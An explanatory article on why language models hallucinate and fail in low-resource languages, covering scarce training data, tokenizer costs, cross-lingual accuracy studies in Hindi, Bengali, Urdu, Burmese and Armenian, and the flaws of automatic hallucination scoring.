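# Hallucination and unreliable zero-shot behaviour of language models in low-resource languages

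## What low-resource languages are and how models come to fail in them

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on a very large amount of writing. Most models the public uses are also instruction-tuned, which means their developers trained them further to follow requests in ordinary language. In English, such a model can usually do a task without any worked examples in the request, which researchers call zero-shot use. In languages with little text online, the same models fail more often, and in ways English speakers seldom see. The best-known failure is hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or that a given source does not support. Other failures look odder, such as a reply in English to a question in Tigrinya.

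A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets (collections of examples that people have marked with the right answer), however many speakers it has. This is a working definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found limited consensus on what it means. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of work on Nigerian languages, puts over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages in the class. The class is coarse, grouping Hausa and Amharic, which each have tens of millions of speakers, with languages that hardly anyone writes. *High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations* (2022) questions whether the term suits a language that millions of people speak, and settles for a relative meaning, in which one language has less written data than another. The relative meaning is probably more useful for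 explaining how models behave.

Africa shows how large the differences are. The continent has over 2,000 languages, but in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) counted only 53 African languages among the 341 that had an active Wikipedia in June 2025. They also looked at FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages for training multilingual models, which holds over 4 billion documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13.3% of these documents and French for about 7%, while all African languages together account for less than 0.5%. Among the African languages, Moroccan Arabic has by far the most documents, followed by Afrikaans. Some governments have noticed the shortage, and Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations (Barker, *Africa’s AI challenge*, 2026).

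### From web text to an answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs web pages, books and other text through the model and gradually adjusts its parameters so that it better predicts the next piece of text. The model learns spelling, grammar and facts this way. If the training text contains little Wolof, many Wolof words appear too rarely for the model to learn how they are used, and information written only in Wolof may be missing altogether. Some text labelled as Wolof may not be Wolof, because corpus builders sort pages by language with automatic classifiers, which make mistakes.

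Models seem to do better in languages with more text. For 14 African languages, Azime and colleagues compared each language's share of FineWeb2 with the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, in that language relative to its score in English. The rank correlation (1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly) was 0.85 for sorting sentences by topic and 0.64 for translation. They acknowledge that 14 languages is a small sample, and FineWeb2 is only a stand-in for OpenAI's training data, which the company does not publish.

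A model trained only on Wolof text would not learn Wolof well. Much of a model's ability in the language comes from transfer. The model uses the same parameters for every language, so patterns and facts learned from English or French pages can help it answer a Wolof question. Transfer is easier between languages that share a script and vocabulary. It also tends to improve understanding more than writing. A model can often guess a sentence's topic from a few familiar words, but to write the sentence it needs every word, correctly inflected and in order. Azime and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted sentences by topic about as well in Amharic as in English, but its performance dropped sharply when it had to translate into Amharic.

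One plausible cause of hallucination is that knowledge learned in one language fails to transfer to another. For example, a model may have learned a fact from English pages but not connect it with the Hausa spelling of a name. The most probable continuation is still a fluent Hausa sentence, but with the wrong name or date, so the failure has no outward sign.

Instruction tuning is the last stage of training, and developers do it mostly in English and a few other large languages. They show the model requests with good replies, or reward the replies that people prefer. This teaches the model habits such as replying in the language of the request, choosing only from the options given and admitting when it doesn't know. These habits may not carry over to a language that was absent from the tuning. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used automatic language identification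 to check the language of its replies. The model answered Swahili prompts in Swahili, but in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara it frequently failed or defaulted to English. They treat the resulting score as a measure of understanding, but a model can misread a question and still answer in good Swahili, or understand a question in Oromo and answer in English. The test is better evidence that the habit of replying in the user's language weakens in some languages.

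### Tokens and what they cost

All of these stages work on text that a tokenizer has cut into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of building that vocabulary, byte-pair encoding. It starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. The procedure finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a training corpus, makes the pair a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common English words end up as single tokens. If a script is rare in the corpus, few of its pairs are merged, so its text stays in fragments, sometimes single bytes. The Ethiopic script of Amharic takes three bytes per character, so a four-character word can take up to twelve tokens.

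In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compared the number of tokens per word in 20 African languages with the number in English, using the same sentences in every language. With cl100k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, English needs 1.23 tokens per word, Hausa 2.14 and Amharic 11.92. Hausa needs 1.74 times as many tokens per word as English, and Amharic 9.68 times as many.

Somide reads these ratios as the extra tokens that speakers pay for the same meaning. They are not quite that, because languages differ in how much they pack into a word. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) contrasts Chinese, with close to one unit of meaning per word, with Malayalam, which strings several together. If the Amharic translation of a sentence has fewer words than the English, a ratio per word overstates its cost. The correction is simple:

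ratio for the same content = ratio per word × (words in the translation ÷ words in the English)

Petrov and colleagues had compared token counts for whole sentences from the same parallel collection, FLORES-200, without counting words. On cl100k_base, they found that Amharic needs 7.68 times as many tokens as English, and Hausa 2.00 times as many. Comparing the two studies implies that Amharic uses about 0.79 words for each English word, and Hausa about 1.15. The per-word ratios therefore overstate how many tokens Amharic needs relative to English, and understate how many Hausa needs. Because word counts do not depend on the tokenizer, the same two factors should also convert Somide's figures for other tokenizers. This can be checked on BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022 that both studies measured. The factors predict ratios of 5.05 for Amharic and 1.77 for Hausa, and Petrov and colleagues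 found 5.07 and 1.78.

| Tokenizer | Hausa, per word | Amharic, per word | Hausa, same content | Amharic, same content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cl100k_base (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) | 1.74 | 9.68 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.72 | 9.67 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| o200k_base (GPT-5) | 1.35 | 7.36 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| BLOOM | 1.54 | 6.37 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.69 | 5.16 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama 4 | 1.51 | 3.05 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
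| Gemma 4 | 1.51 | 2.47 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

All figures are multiples of the English value. The per-word figures are Somide's. Petrov and colleagues measured the same-content figures for cl100k_base and BLOOM, and the other same-content figures are estimates from the two factors.

The improvement is large for Amharic, which needed nearly eight times as many tokens as English for the same content with GPT-4's tokenizer and needs about twice as many with that of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Amharic doesn't need many more tokens than Hausa on Gemma 4, although the gap looks considerably wider when tokens are counted per word. GPT-5's tokenizer has improved much less.

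A larger vocabulary helps a language only if it includes tokens that suit that language. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to about 200,000 and trained on ten times as much multilingual text, and the number of tokens per word in Amharic, relative to English, fell by two thirds. Gemma 4's vocabulary of 262,000 barely helps with N'Ko, a West African script, which still takes 8.73 times as many tokens per word as English, while Qwen 3 gets the ratio down to 5.96 with a vocabulary of 152,000. Petrov and colleagues found that XLM-R, an older multilingual model, was already close to parity, needing only 1.34 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, and 1.40 times as many for Hausa. GPT-4 needed far more tokens for Amharic because of how OpenAI's tokenizer allocated its vocabulary. The language itself contributed very little, since Amharic translations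 have about a third fewer characters than the English.

Token counts matter because companies charge by the token and a model can take in only a limited number at once. Somide calculates that a service on GPT-5 handling a million queries a month would cost $182,669 a year in English and $1,345,279 in Amharic, assuming 1,000 words per query in either language. If the queries had the same content in both languages, the Amharic bill would be about $1.07 million, still almost six times the English one. Similarly, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words, but only as much Amharic as would translate to some 18,000 English words. These figures are for general prose. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), an audit of programming explanations, cautions that technical vocabulary often behaves differently.

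It is much less clear whether splitting words into more tokens also makes a model less accurate. Somide compared the ratios with GPT-4o's accuracy on AfroBench, a set of tests in African languages, and found no correlation across 15 languages (0.04, where 0 means no linear relation). GPT-4o does badly in Wolof, which needs few tokens per word, and a good deal better in Amharic, which needs nearly five times as many. But 14 of the 15 languages have ratios between 1.35 and 2.26, so Amharic supplies nearly all the spread, and the languages also differ in how much training text they have. A real effect could easily go undetected in such data. Azime and colleagues suspect that tokenization is behind Gemini's poor translation into Amharic, but they did not test this.

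### Four kinds of failure

The failures that researchers report fall roughly into four kinds. The examples here are illustrations.

- Invented content. Someone asks in Hausa who founded a local school, and the model supplies a name and a year, neither of them real.
- Language confusion, which is output wholly or partly in a language other than the one the user wanted. A question in Tigrinya gets a sensible answer in English.
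- Label drift. In a classification task, the answers leave the allowed set of labels or move towards one label whatever the text says. A user asks for Yoruba posts to be marked positive, negative or neutral, and the model returns "mixed", which is an invalid label. Or it returns "neutral" for nearly every post, which is label collapse.
- Mismatch with what users expect. A request in Amharic for a letter to an elderly uncle produces correct sentences that address him with the familiar "you" instead of the polite one.

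Here, "label drift" always refers to the model's own answers. In machine learning, the term also commonly means a change in label frequencies over time, as when complaints become a larger share of a company's mail. That kind of drift reflects a change in the world, and the model may still be working well.

Invented content can fail on factuality, because it is false, or on faithfulness, because a text that the model was supposed to follow does not support it. An answer can easily fail in only one of these ways. If a news item gives 2018 as the opening year of a bridge that opened in 2019, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false. A summary that gives the correct year is unfaithful because the news item does not support it, and a study that checks summaries against their sources will count it as a hallucination.

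Hallucination is different from a plain lack of ability. A model that mistakes the Hausa word for "bridge" and writes about a road has misread the text, not made up a fact to fill a gap in its knowledge, but many scoring schemes would record both as the same error. Treating them alike is often tolerable in English, because the model nearly always interprets the question correctly. In a low-resource language it may often fail to, so a higher rate of wrong answers can reflect poor reading as much as a greater tendency to invent.

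The available evidence depends on the kind of failure. To measure factual errors, researchers ask the same question in several languages or estimate how much of a long answer is invented. Translations and summaries can be compared with their source text. Classification tests have a fixed list of labels, so a program can spot an invalid one. Software can also identify the language of a reply, though less reliably for small languages. The fourth kind of failure often has no answer key, so the evidence has to come from speakers, some of whom told Azime and colleagues that they doubted the translation tools they had. Trials of remedies repeat one or more of these measurements after changing the prompt, the documents supplied or the model's training. Other studies test whether a detector can pick out the bad answers before a user relies on them.

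## The same factual question asked in several languages

The most direct way to see how language affects a model's answers is to translate questions with known answers, put every version to the same model and compare the share it gets right in each language. If a model names the capital of a county correctly in English but wrongly in Bengali, it has evidently learned the fact. It may have misread the Bengali question, or the fact may not have transferred to Bengali. The test itself may also be at fault, if the translation garbled the name or the scoring program rejected a correct answer.

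### Capitals, countries and official languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, ran this experiment in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They started from TREx, an English collection of over 11 million facts from Wikipedia, and kept three kinds of question about a place: its capital, the country it lies in, and its official language. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate the names and answers. The resulting dataset, mTREx, has about 2,400 to 2,500 questions of each kind in each language. They tested four open models from 2024 and early 2025 zero-shot on these questions: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B (the number before the B is the parameter count in billions). The instructions, written in the language of the question, were to answer briefly and only in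 that language.

One of the questions is about the capital of Irion County, Texas. Llama 70B correctly answers Mertzon in English and German. It answers Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali, both small towns in other US states, and its Urdu answer is also wrong. The Hindi and Bengali answers are the right kind of place, so the model seems to have interpreted the question correctly. This is what one would expect if the fact had failed to transfer from English.

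| Average accuracy of the four models (%) | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| Country | 78 | 51 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Official language | 81 | 74 | 41 | 31 | 38 |
| Multiple choice, science | 61 | 54 | 42 | 42 | not covered |
| Multiple choice, humanities | 66 | 56 | 46 | 42 | not covered |

On the three mTREx tests, accuracy in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu was 49–66% lower than in English, measured as a share of the English score. In German it was 9–35% lower.

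A model's English score was a poor guide to its scores in other languages. Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, which are about the same size, got 73% and 77% of the country questions right in English but 5% and 31% in Bengali. Llama 70B did better, with 84% in English and 45% in Bengali, but it must have got at least 39% of the questions right in English and wrong in Bengali. Size helped little on capitals in Urdu, where Llama's score rose from 28% with the 8B model to 31% with the 70B, while its English score rose from 74% to 86%.

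The multiple-choice rows come from Global MMLU, a multilingual version of a widely used exam-style test with four options per question. Here the models also saw two worked examples. The falls in Hindi and Bengali look milder, at 30–36%, but this is partly an illusion, because a model that picks at random still gets 25%. Mistral 7B scored 24% in Hindi and 23% in Bengali on the science questions, so it had nothing left to lose. A rough correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly:

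share known = (accuracy − 25) ÷ 75

In science, the corrected scores are 48% for English and 23% for Bengali, a relative drop of about 53%. Across both subjects and both languages, the corrected drops are roughly 50–60%, about as large as on the open questions.

Datta and colleagues also measured how widely the models spread probability across tokens. For the first token of an answer about a capital, Mistral 24B's entropy was 0.325 in English and 1.762 in Urdu, where 0 would mean that all the probability was on one token. The higher entropy in Urdu is consistent with guessing, though some of the difference may come from names with several Urdu spellings. Datta and colleagues suspect that inefficient tokenization contributes to the errors, since the languages that needed more tokens per byte had lower accuracy. With only five languages, its effect is hard to separate from that of the amount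 of training text, as it was in Somide's data. Hallucination detectors lost much less accuracy between languages than the models did.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

In mTREx, a program marks an answer correct if it contains the exact text of the reference answer. Every other answer counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is 100% minus the accuracy. This includes "I don't know", an answer to a misread question, and probably the right name in the wrong script, since "Mertzon" in Latin letters does not match a Bengali reference. Script mismatches could well have occurred, because the models often replied in English before the researchers told them not to.

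Foreign names also have more than one reasonable spelling in Hindi or Bengali. Asked for the capital of Fayette County, Illinois, Llama 70B correctly answered Vandalia, but the program marked it wrong because its Hindi spelling put the long "a" in a different syllable from the reference. In English, the program sometimes accepts wrong answers. One answer wrongly named Hancock as the seat of Houghton County, but it passed because it repeated the county's name and the reference answer is "Houghton". Both kinds of error make the gap between English and these two languages look wider than it is.

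A person checked 50 of Llama 70B's answers for each kind of question in each language, which gives an estimate of how much the program's grading errors widen the measured gap between English and the other languages. On questions about capitals, the program agreed with this person on 90% of the answers in English and 80–82% in the other languages. On questions about countries, it agreed on 96% in English and 90–96% in the other languages. Most of the disagreements outside English were right answers that the program had rejected.

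Suppose, as an extreme case, that every disagreement in the other languages was a correct answer that the program had rejected, and every disagreement in English was a wrong answer that it had accepted. On capitals, Llama 70B's accuracy would then be 76% in English (instead of 86%) and 51% in Urdu (instead of 31%), and the gap would shrink from 55 points to 25. On countries, it would shrink only from 41 points to 31. The assumption is certainly too generous, since it would also put German far ahead of English on capitals, and samples of 50 are small. But it suggests that the result for country questions is more reliable. Some differences between the low-resource languages are also doubtful. Llama 70B got 40% on official languages in Bengali and 62% in Hindi, but Bengali also had the lowest agreement, 78%, so much of that difference could be due to spelling.

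German is a useful control because it has plenty of training text, yet average accuracy on the country questions fell from 78% in English to 51% in German. Translation and matching probably lower scores in any language other than English. Accuracy in Bengali on these questions was 64% lower than in English, but 45% lower than in German.

Mistranslation is a smaller concern. The researchers, who included native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, checked 600 translated question-answer pairs and judged about 90% of them correct. Most of the errors were variant spellings of names, and errors in a tenth of the questions couldn't cut a score in half. The choice of facts matters more for interpreting the results. Few people have written about Irion County in Bengali, so mTREx mostly measures how well models can use knowledge from English pages in other languages. The same models might do better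 on Bengali questions about the districts of Bangladesh.

### Burmese questions about mpox

Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied Burmese and Armenian without an English comparison. They kept the language fixed and varied the prompt and the supporting material. Their figures can therefore show how often models go wrong in these languages, but not how much of the error is due to the language.

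The Burmese part used 99 questions and answers about mpox, the disease formerly called monkeypox. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a 70B Llama (version 3.1 in the paper's text but 3.3 in its results), Google's Gemini 2.5, and SeaLLM 1.5B, a small model for Southeast Asian languages. The researchers tried four prompting styles: no worked examples, one example, three examples, and three examples plus an instruction to reason step by step.

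A second program, a natural language inference model, then compared each answer with the reference. It labelled the answer "entailment" if the answer followed from the reference, "contradiction" if the two conflicted, and "neutral" otherwise. The hallucination rate is the share of answers labelled "contradiction".

| Hallucination rate, Burmese (% of answers) | No example | One example | Three examples | Three, with reasoning |
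|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama 70B | 8.1 | 5.6 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| SeaLLM 1.5B | 5.1 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 |

For Llama 8B and Gemini, the contradiction rate falls at every step from left to right. For Llama 70B, it triples between one example and three, which Trivedi and colleagues call abnormal but don't explain. With 99 questions, each answer changes the rate by about one percentage point. Five contradictions in 99 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, a range that includes most of the rates in the table.

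The prompts differ in more than the number of examples. The zero-shot prompt just requests an accurate and concise answer in Burmese. The other three tell the model not to guess and, on questions about prevention, to give only information it is certain of. The example in the one-shot prompt is a question about the symptoms of mpox and its answer, and the test includes the same question. A lower rate could come from the examples, the warnings, or facts supplied in the prompt.

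### Why vague answers lower the rate

SeaLLM is the smallest model in the table by a wide margin and has the lowest rate without examples. The formula explains a good deal of this:

hallucination rate = contradictions ÷ (entailments + neutral answers + contradictions)

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gives 80 answers that follow from the reference, 10 that are neutral and 10 that contradict it. Model B gives 20 that follow from the reference, 75 that are neutral and 5 that contradict it. Contradictions make up 10% of Model A's answers and 5% of Model B's, so Model B looks twice as reliable although it gave a quarter as many supported answers. By this measure, a model that answered every question with "Mpox is a disease" could score 0%. Leaving out the neutral answers reverses the order, because 10 of Model A's 90 remaining answers contradict the reference (11%), compared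 with 5 of Model B's 25 (20%).

SeaLLM is a lot like model B. Trivedi and colleagues found that 40–50% of its responses were very generic, and they note that such answers lower the hallucination rate. Its answer to a question about mpox symptoms was that there are many, mainly fever and skin problems, and that one should be careful. The reference answer lists severe headache, muscle aches, swollen lymph nodes and several others. Its answer to a question about who is most at risk in effect named diseases and symptoms instead of groups of people.

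In the same experiment, the researchers also used another program to score how close each answer was in meaning to the reference, and counted a score below 0.50 as hallucinated. SeaLLM had the lowest average of the four models in every prompting style, from 0.421 to 0.508, although the other measure put it at or near the top in most columns. The two measures also disagreed about step-by-step reasoning, which gave every model its lowest similarity score but gave Llama 8B and Gemini their lowest contradiction rates. The added reasoning may have made answers harder to compare with a short reference, so that more of them were classed as neutral.

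The remedy is to count correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives one point for a correct answer, deducts one for an incorrect answer and gives zero for an abstention. Under this scoring, model A averages 0.70 and model B 0.15 if neutral answers count as abstentions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on AA-Omniscience. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more correct and more incorrect answers. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on this benchmark for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance. AA-Omniscience does not compare languages, but the same scoring would work for questions in Burmese.

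### Armenian questions, and a human check

For Armenian, Trivedi and colleagues used only the first 50 test questions of SynDARin, a reading-comprehension dataset, because their free accounts limited their number of requests. They ran the questions on Llama 70B, Gemini 2.5 and HyGPT 10B, a model built for Armenian. Each model answered first with a passage and four options, then with only the passage, then with neither. The prompting style made almost no difference, unlike in Burmese.

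| Armenian, 50 questions | Passage and options: correct (%) | Passage only: hallucination rate (%) | No passage or options: hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 64 | 26 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 76 | 30 | 42 |
| HyGPT 10B | 64 | 24 | 56 |

Removing the passage raises the rate for all three models, most of all for HyGPT, which seems to contain the least relevant knowledge. That is plausible, but the rates again count "contradiction" labels. In this test, people also judged whether the answers were true.

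When Llama was given the passage, the program labelled 13 of its 50 answers (26%) as contradictions. People judged nine of these to be true. They also found nine false answers that the program had missed, five labelled "neutral" and four labelled "entailment". Llama therefore gave between 9 and 13 wrong answers, depending on how many of the other four contradictions were admissions that it didn't know. The published rate of 26% is about right or somewhat too high, but most of the answers counted in it were true.

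HyGPT's published rate of 24% is far too low. It is based on 12 contradictions in 50 answers, two of which people judged to be true. The other ten, plus nine false "neutral" answers and seven false "entailment" answers, make 26 wrong answers, or 52%. Gemini had the highest published rate but only nine false answers outside the contradictions. If nearly all of its contradictions were true, as the human counts imply, its real rate was about 18%. Gemini would then rank best, and HyGPT, which has the best published rate, would rank worst.

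These recalculations depend on counts that do not fully agree with each other. People judged 17 of Gemini's contradictions to be true, although 30% of 50 is only 15. In the run without a passage, the counts for Llama and Gemini add up to more than 50. The rates and the human counts may come from runs with different prompts, which could explain the mismatch. The new order of the models is therefore tentative, but it is much clearer that the automatic labels are unreliable in Armenian.

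The program made some bad errors. It labelled the answer "It was held in Tallinn" a contradiction of the reference "Tallinn", and it accepted March 1945 as following from March 1947 and weightlifting as following from wrestling. The Tallinn question is also flawed. It is about where the 1980 Summer Olympics were held, which was Moscow, with only the sailing in Tallinn. A model that answered correctly from its own knowledge would therefore have contradicted the reference.

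### Where newer models stand

Developers' own tests on translated questions show a gap that has narrowed a great deal since 2023, though at different times for different languages. In the system card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, OpenAI reported zero-shot accuracy on a translated set of school science questions, ARC-Easy:

| Accuracy on translated ARC-Easy (%) | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Northern Sotho | Yoruba |
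|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 |

GPT-4 nearly closed the gap in Swahili but barely improved in Hausa, Northern Sotho or Yoruba, where it still scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scores in those three languages jumped with GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 scored 6.1% in Amharic, far below chance, so it must often have failed to give a valid option.

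The Claude models show where the gap stood in late 2026. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives zero-shot scores on Global MMLU as a percentage of the same model's score in English:

| Share of English score (%) | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
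| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

In an earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, the Claude models of the time scored 52.7% to 80.3% as high in Yoruba as in English, and 78.3% to 91.1% as high in Swahili. In an even older Anthropic table, the lowest figures were 46.1% for Yoruba and 64.7% for Swahili. Haiku 5.5, the weakest model in the current table, does better in Yoruba than the best model did then. Some of the rise may come from a change of test, since the older tables used a different translation of MMLU, which professional translators made in 14 languages.

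The comparison with Datta and colleagues is somewhat more direct, because they also used Global MMLU. In their tests, Llama 3.3 70B scored 14% lower in Bengali than in English on science and 21% lower on humanities. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 5.5 scored 4.6% lower in Bengali than in English, and Fable 5.2 scored 0.8% lower. The conditions still differ, because Anthropic used the full range of subjects, let the models reason at maximum effort and left out unanswered questions (at most 1.7% of the total).

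For the strongest models, then, the gap on this kind of test has nearly closed in Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, and is small in Yoruba. For smaller models it remains noticeable, and a ratio makes it look smaller than it is. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% right in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, and its share of wrong answers would more than double, from 10% to 22%. For Fable 5.2, starting from 95% in English, the share would rise from 5% to 6.4%. (Both English scores are assumptions, as the page gives only ratios.)

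A smaller gap on multiple-choice tests does not show that the gap in factual recall has closed to the same extent, because recognising the right option is easier than producing a name. In Bengali, Llama 70B lost 14–21% of its English score on multiple choice but 46–57% on the open questions of mTREx, although spelling accounts for part of the mTREx loss. A strong model with a gap of 1% on Global MMLU could well have a larger one when a user asks a question in Yoruba without answer options.

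Translated questions also leave out much of what speakers ask about. In June 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on INCLUDE, whose questions come from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages. The model scored 90.5%, compared with 93.2% on Global MMLU. The tests differ in difficulty and in languages, so the 2.7-point gap can't be attributed entirely to local knowledge. Global MMLU covers 42 languages, but not Burmese, Armenian, Urdu, Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara.

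## Estimates of how much invented content long answers contain

A long answer, such as a biography, can mix correct and invented details, so researchers estimate what share of it is invented instead of marking the whole text right or wrong. Some train a detector, a program that uses a reference text to flag each suspect token in the answer. Others have a language model split the answer into short claims, such as "she was born in Lahore", and check each claim against the reference. Both methods need a good reference and a reliable checking program, which are harder to find in languages with little text.

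The broadest study found no relation between the hallucination rate and the amount of text a language has online, while other studies found that the rate rises steeply as text gets scarcer.

### A detector for 30 languages

The broadest study is ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025). Few labelled examples of hallucination existed outside English, so they started with the training set of FAVA, about 30,000 English texts with errors that a language model had inserted and marked, and machine-translated it into 30 languages. They then trained Llama 3 8B on this data to label each token of an answer as hallucinated or not, with the relevant Wikipedia text placed before the answer.

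The researchers then measured how often the detector is wrong. For 300 questions in each language, GPT-4 wrote a short answer from a reference passage and inserted six kinds of error, such as wrong names, contradictions and unverifiable statements. This test set, called mFAVA, is described as silver data because a model supplied the labels. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, people also marked the errors, producing gold data.

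The gold labels are not fully independent of GPT-4. Annotators could take part only if they reached 40% agreement with GPT-4's labels on ten samples. When five annotators had labelled the same answer, the researchers kept the labels of the one who agreed most with GPT-4. Annotators also thought 46.5% of the inserted errors were unlikely or very unlikely to fool a reader.

To get real answers, the researchers drew 25,685 articles from the Wikipedias of the 30 languages and had GPT-4 write one or two questions about each. They put the resulting 51,133 questions to 11 open instruction-tuned models of at most 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The models answered from memory, and the detector flagged suspect tokens. A correction then allows for the detector's mistakes:

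hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. If the detector has 80% precision and 50% recall and flags 100 tokens out of 1,000, then 80 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Those 80 are half of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is 160 and the hallucination rate is 16%.

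The correction can be inaccurate because a detector's precision depends on how common errors are in the text. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 40% of the tokens in the test answers are hallucinated, its precision is 91%. In real answers with only 5% hallucinated tokens, it would flag 8.75% of all tokens, and the corrected rate would be 10%, twice the true figure. GPT-4 inserted nearly 42,000 errors into roughly 9,000 test answers, an average of between four and five per answer of three to five sentences. If real answers have fewer errors than that, the published rates are too high.

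### Hebrew and Sindhi

Averaged over the languages, the estimated share of hallucinated tokens ranges from about 7% for the best models, the two versions of Gemma, to 12% for the worst. Sindhi had the lowest rate, 5.83%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, 16.81%. Across all 30 languages, ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between the rate and a language's digital footprint, which they measured by its number of Wikipedia articles and its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The models wrote longer answers in higher-resource languages, and these answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total but not a larger share.

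Most of the difference between the Hebrew and Sindhi rates comes from the correction. In Hebrew the detector has a precision of 83% but a recall of only 33%, so the formula multiplies the flagged share by 2.5. In Sindhi the precision is 82% and the recall is 69%, so the formula multiplies it by 1.2. Dividing the published rates by these factors shows that the detector flagged about 6.7% of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi. Hebrew's rate is only about a third higher than Sindhi's before the correction, but nearly three times as high after it. The large correction for Hebrew may be right, since the detector misses two thirds of the errors, but it relies on a recall measured with errors that GPT-4 inserted and labelled. No Hebrew speaker marked the test answers.

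To support the silver labels, ul Islam and colleagues estimated the hallucination rates of three models in the five gold languages with both silver and gold labels. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. Some of that correlation is built in, which weakens the support, because both estimates start from the same count of flagged tokens and differ within a language only by a constant factor. Switching to gold labels lowers the German rates by about a quarter and raises the Turkish ones by about a tenth. All five languages also have plenty of text, so the comparison can't show how well the silver labels work in a low-resource language such as Sindhi.

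The choice of languages also makes a relation with digital footprint harder to find. The 30 languages do not include English. At the other end, the researchers had to leave out languages such as Amharic, Hausa, Tamil and Aymara because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce the test data. One would expect smaller models to do worst in these languages.

The study found higher hallucination rates in models whose developers declare support for more languages, with a correlation of 0.88. The published p-value of 0.049 is what this correlation gives with only five data points. Declared support ranges from one language for Gemma 2, officially an English model, to 35 for EuroLLM. The models also differ in many other ways, so the result is at most suggestive.

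### Answering from a supplied passage

The results for Icelandic are very different. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models on 1,000 questions each in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, supplies a Wikipedia article that contains the answer word for word, so it measures faithfulness to a text, whereas ul Islam and colleagues tested models' knowledge. Many of the answers in MultiWikiQHalluA are probably short.

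GPT-5 mini changed facts, dates and numbers in correct answers, mostly in subtle ways. A small classifier learned from these altered answers to flag the changed tokens.

| Flagged tokens / answers with a flagged token (%) | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 / 7 | 9 / 17 | 17 / 52 | 36 / 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 8 / 13 | 20 / 27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 8 / 12 | 17 / 26 |
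| Cogito 32B | 1 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 9 | 18 / 18 |
| Cogito 70B | 2 / 3 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 8 | 15 / 19 |

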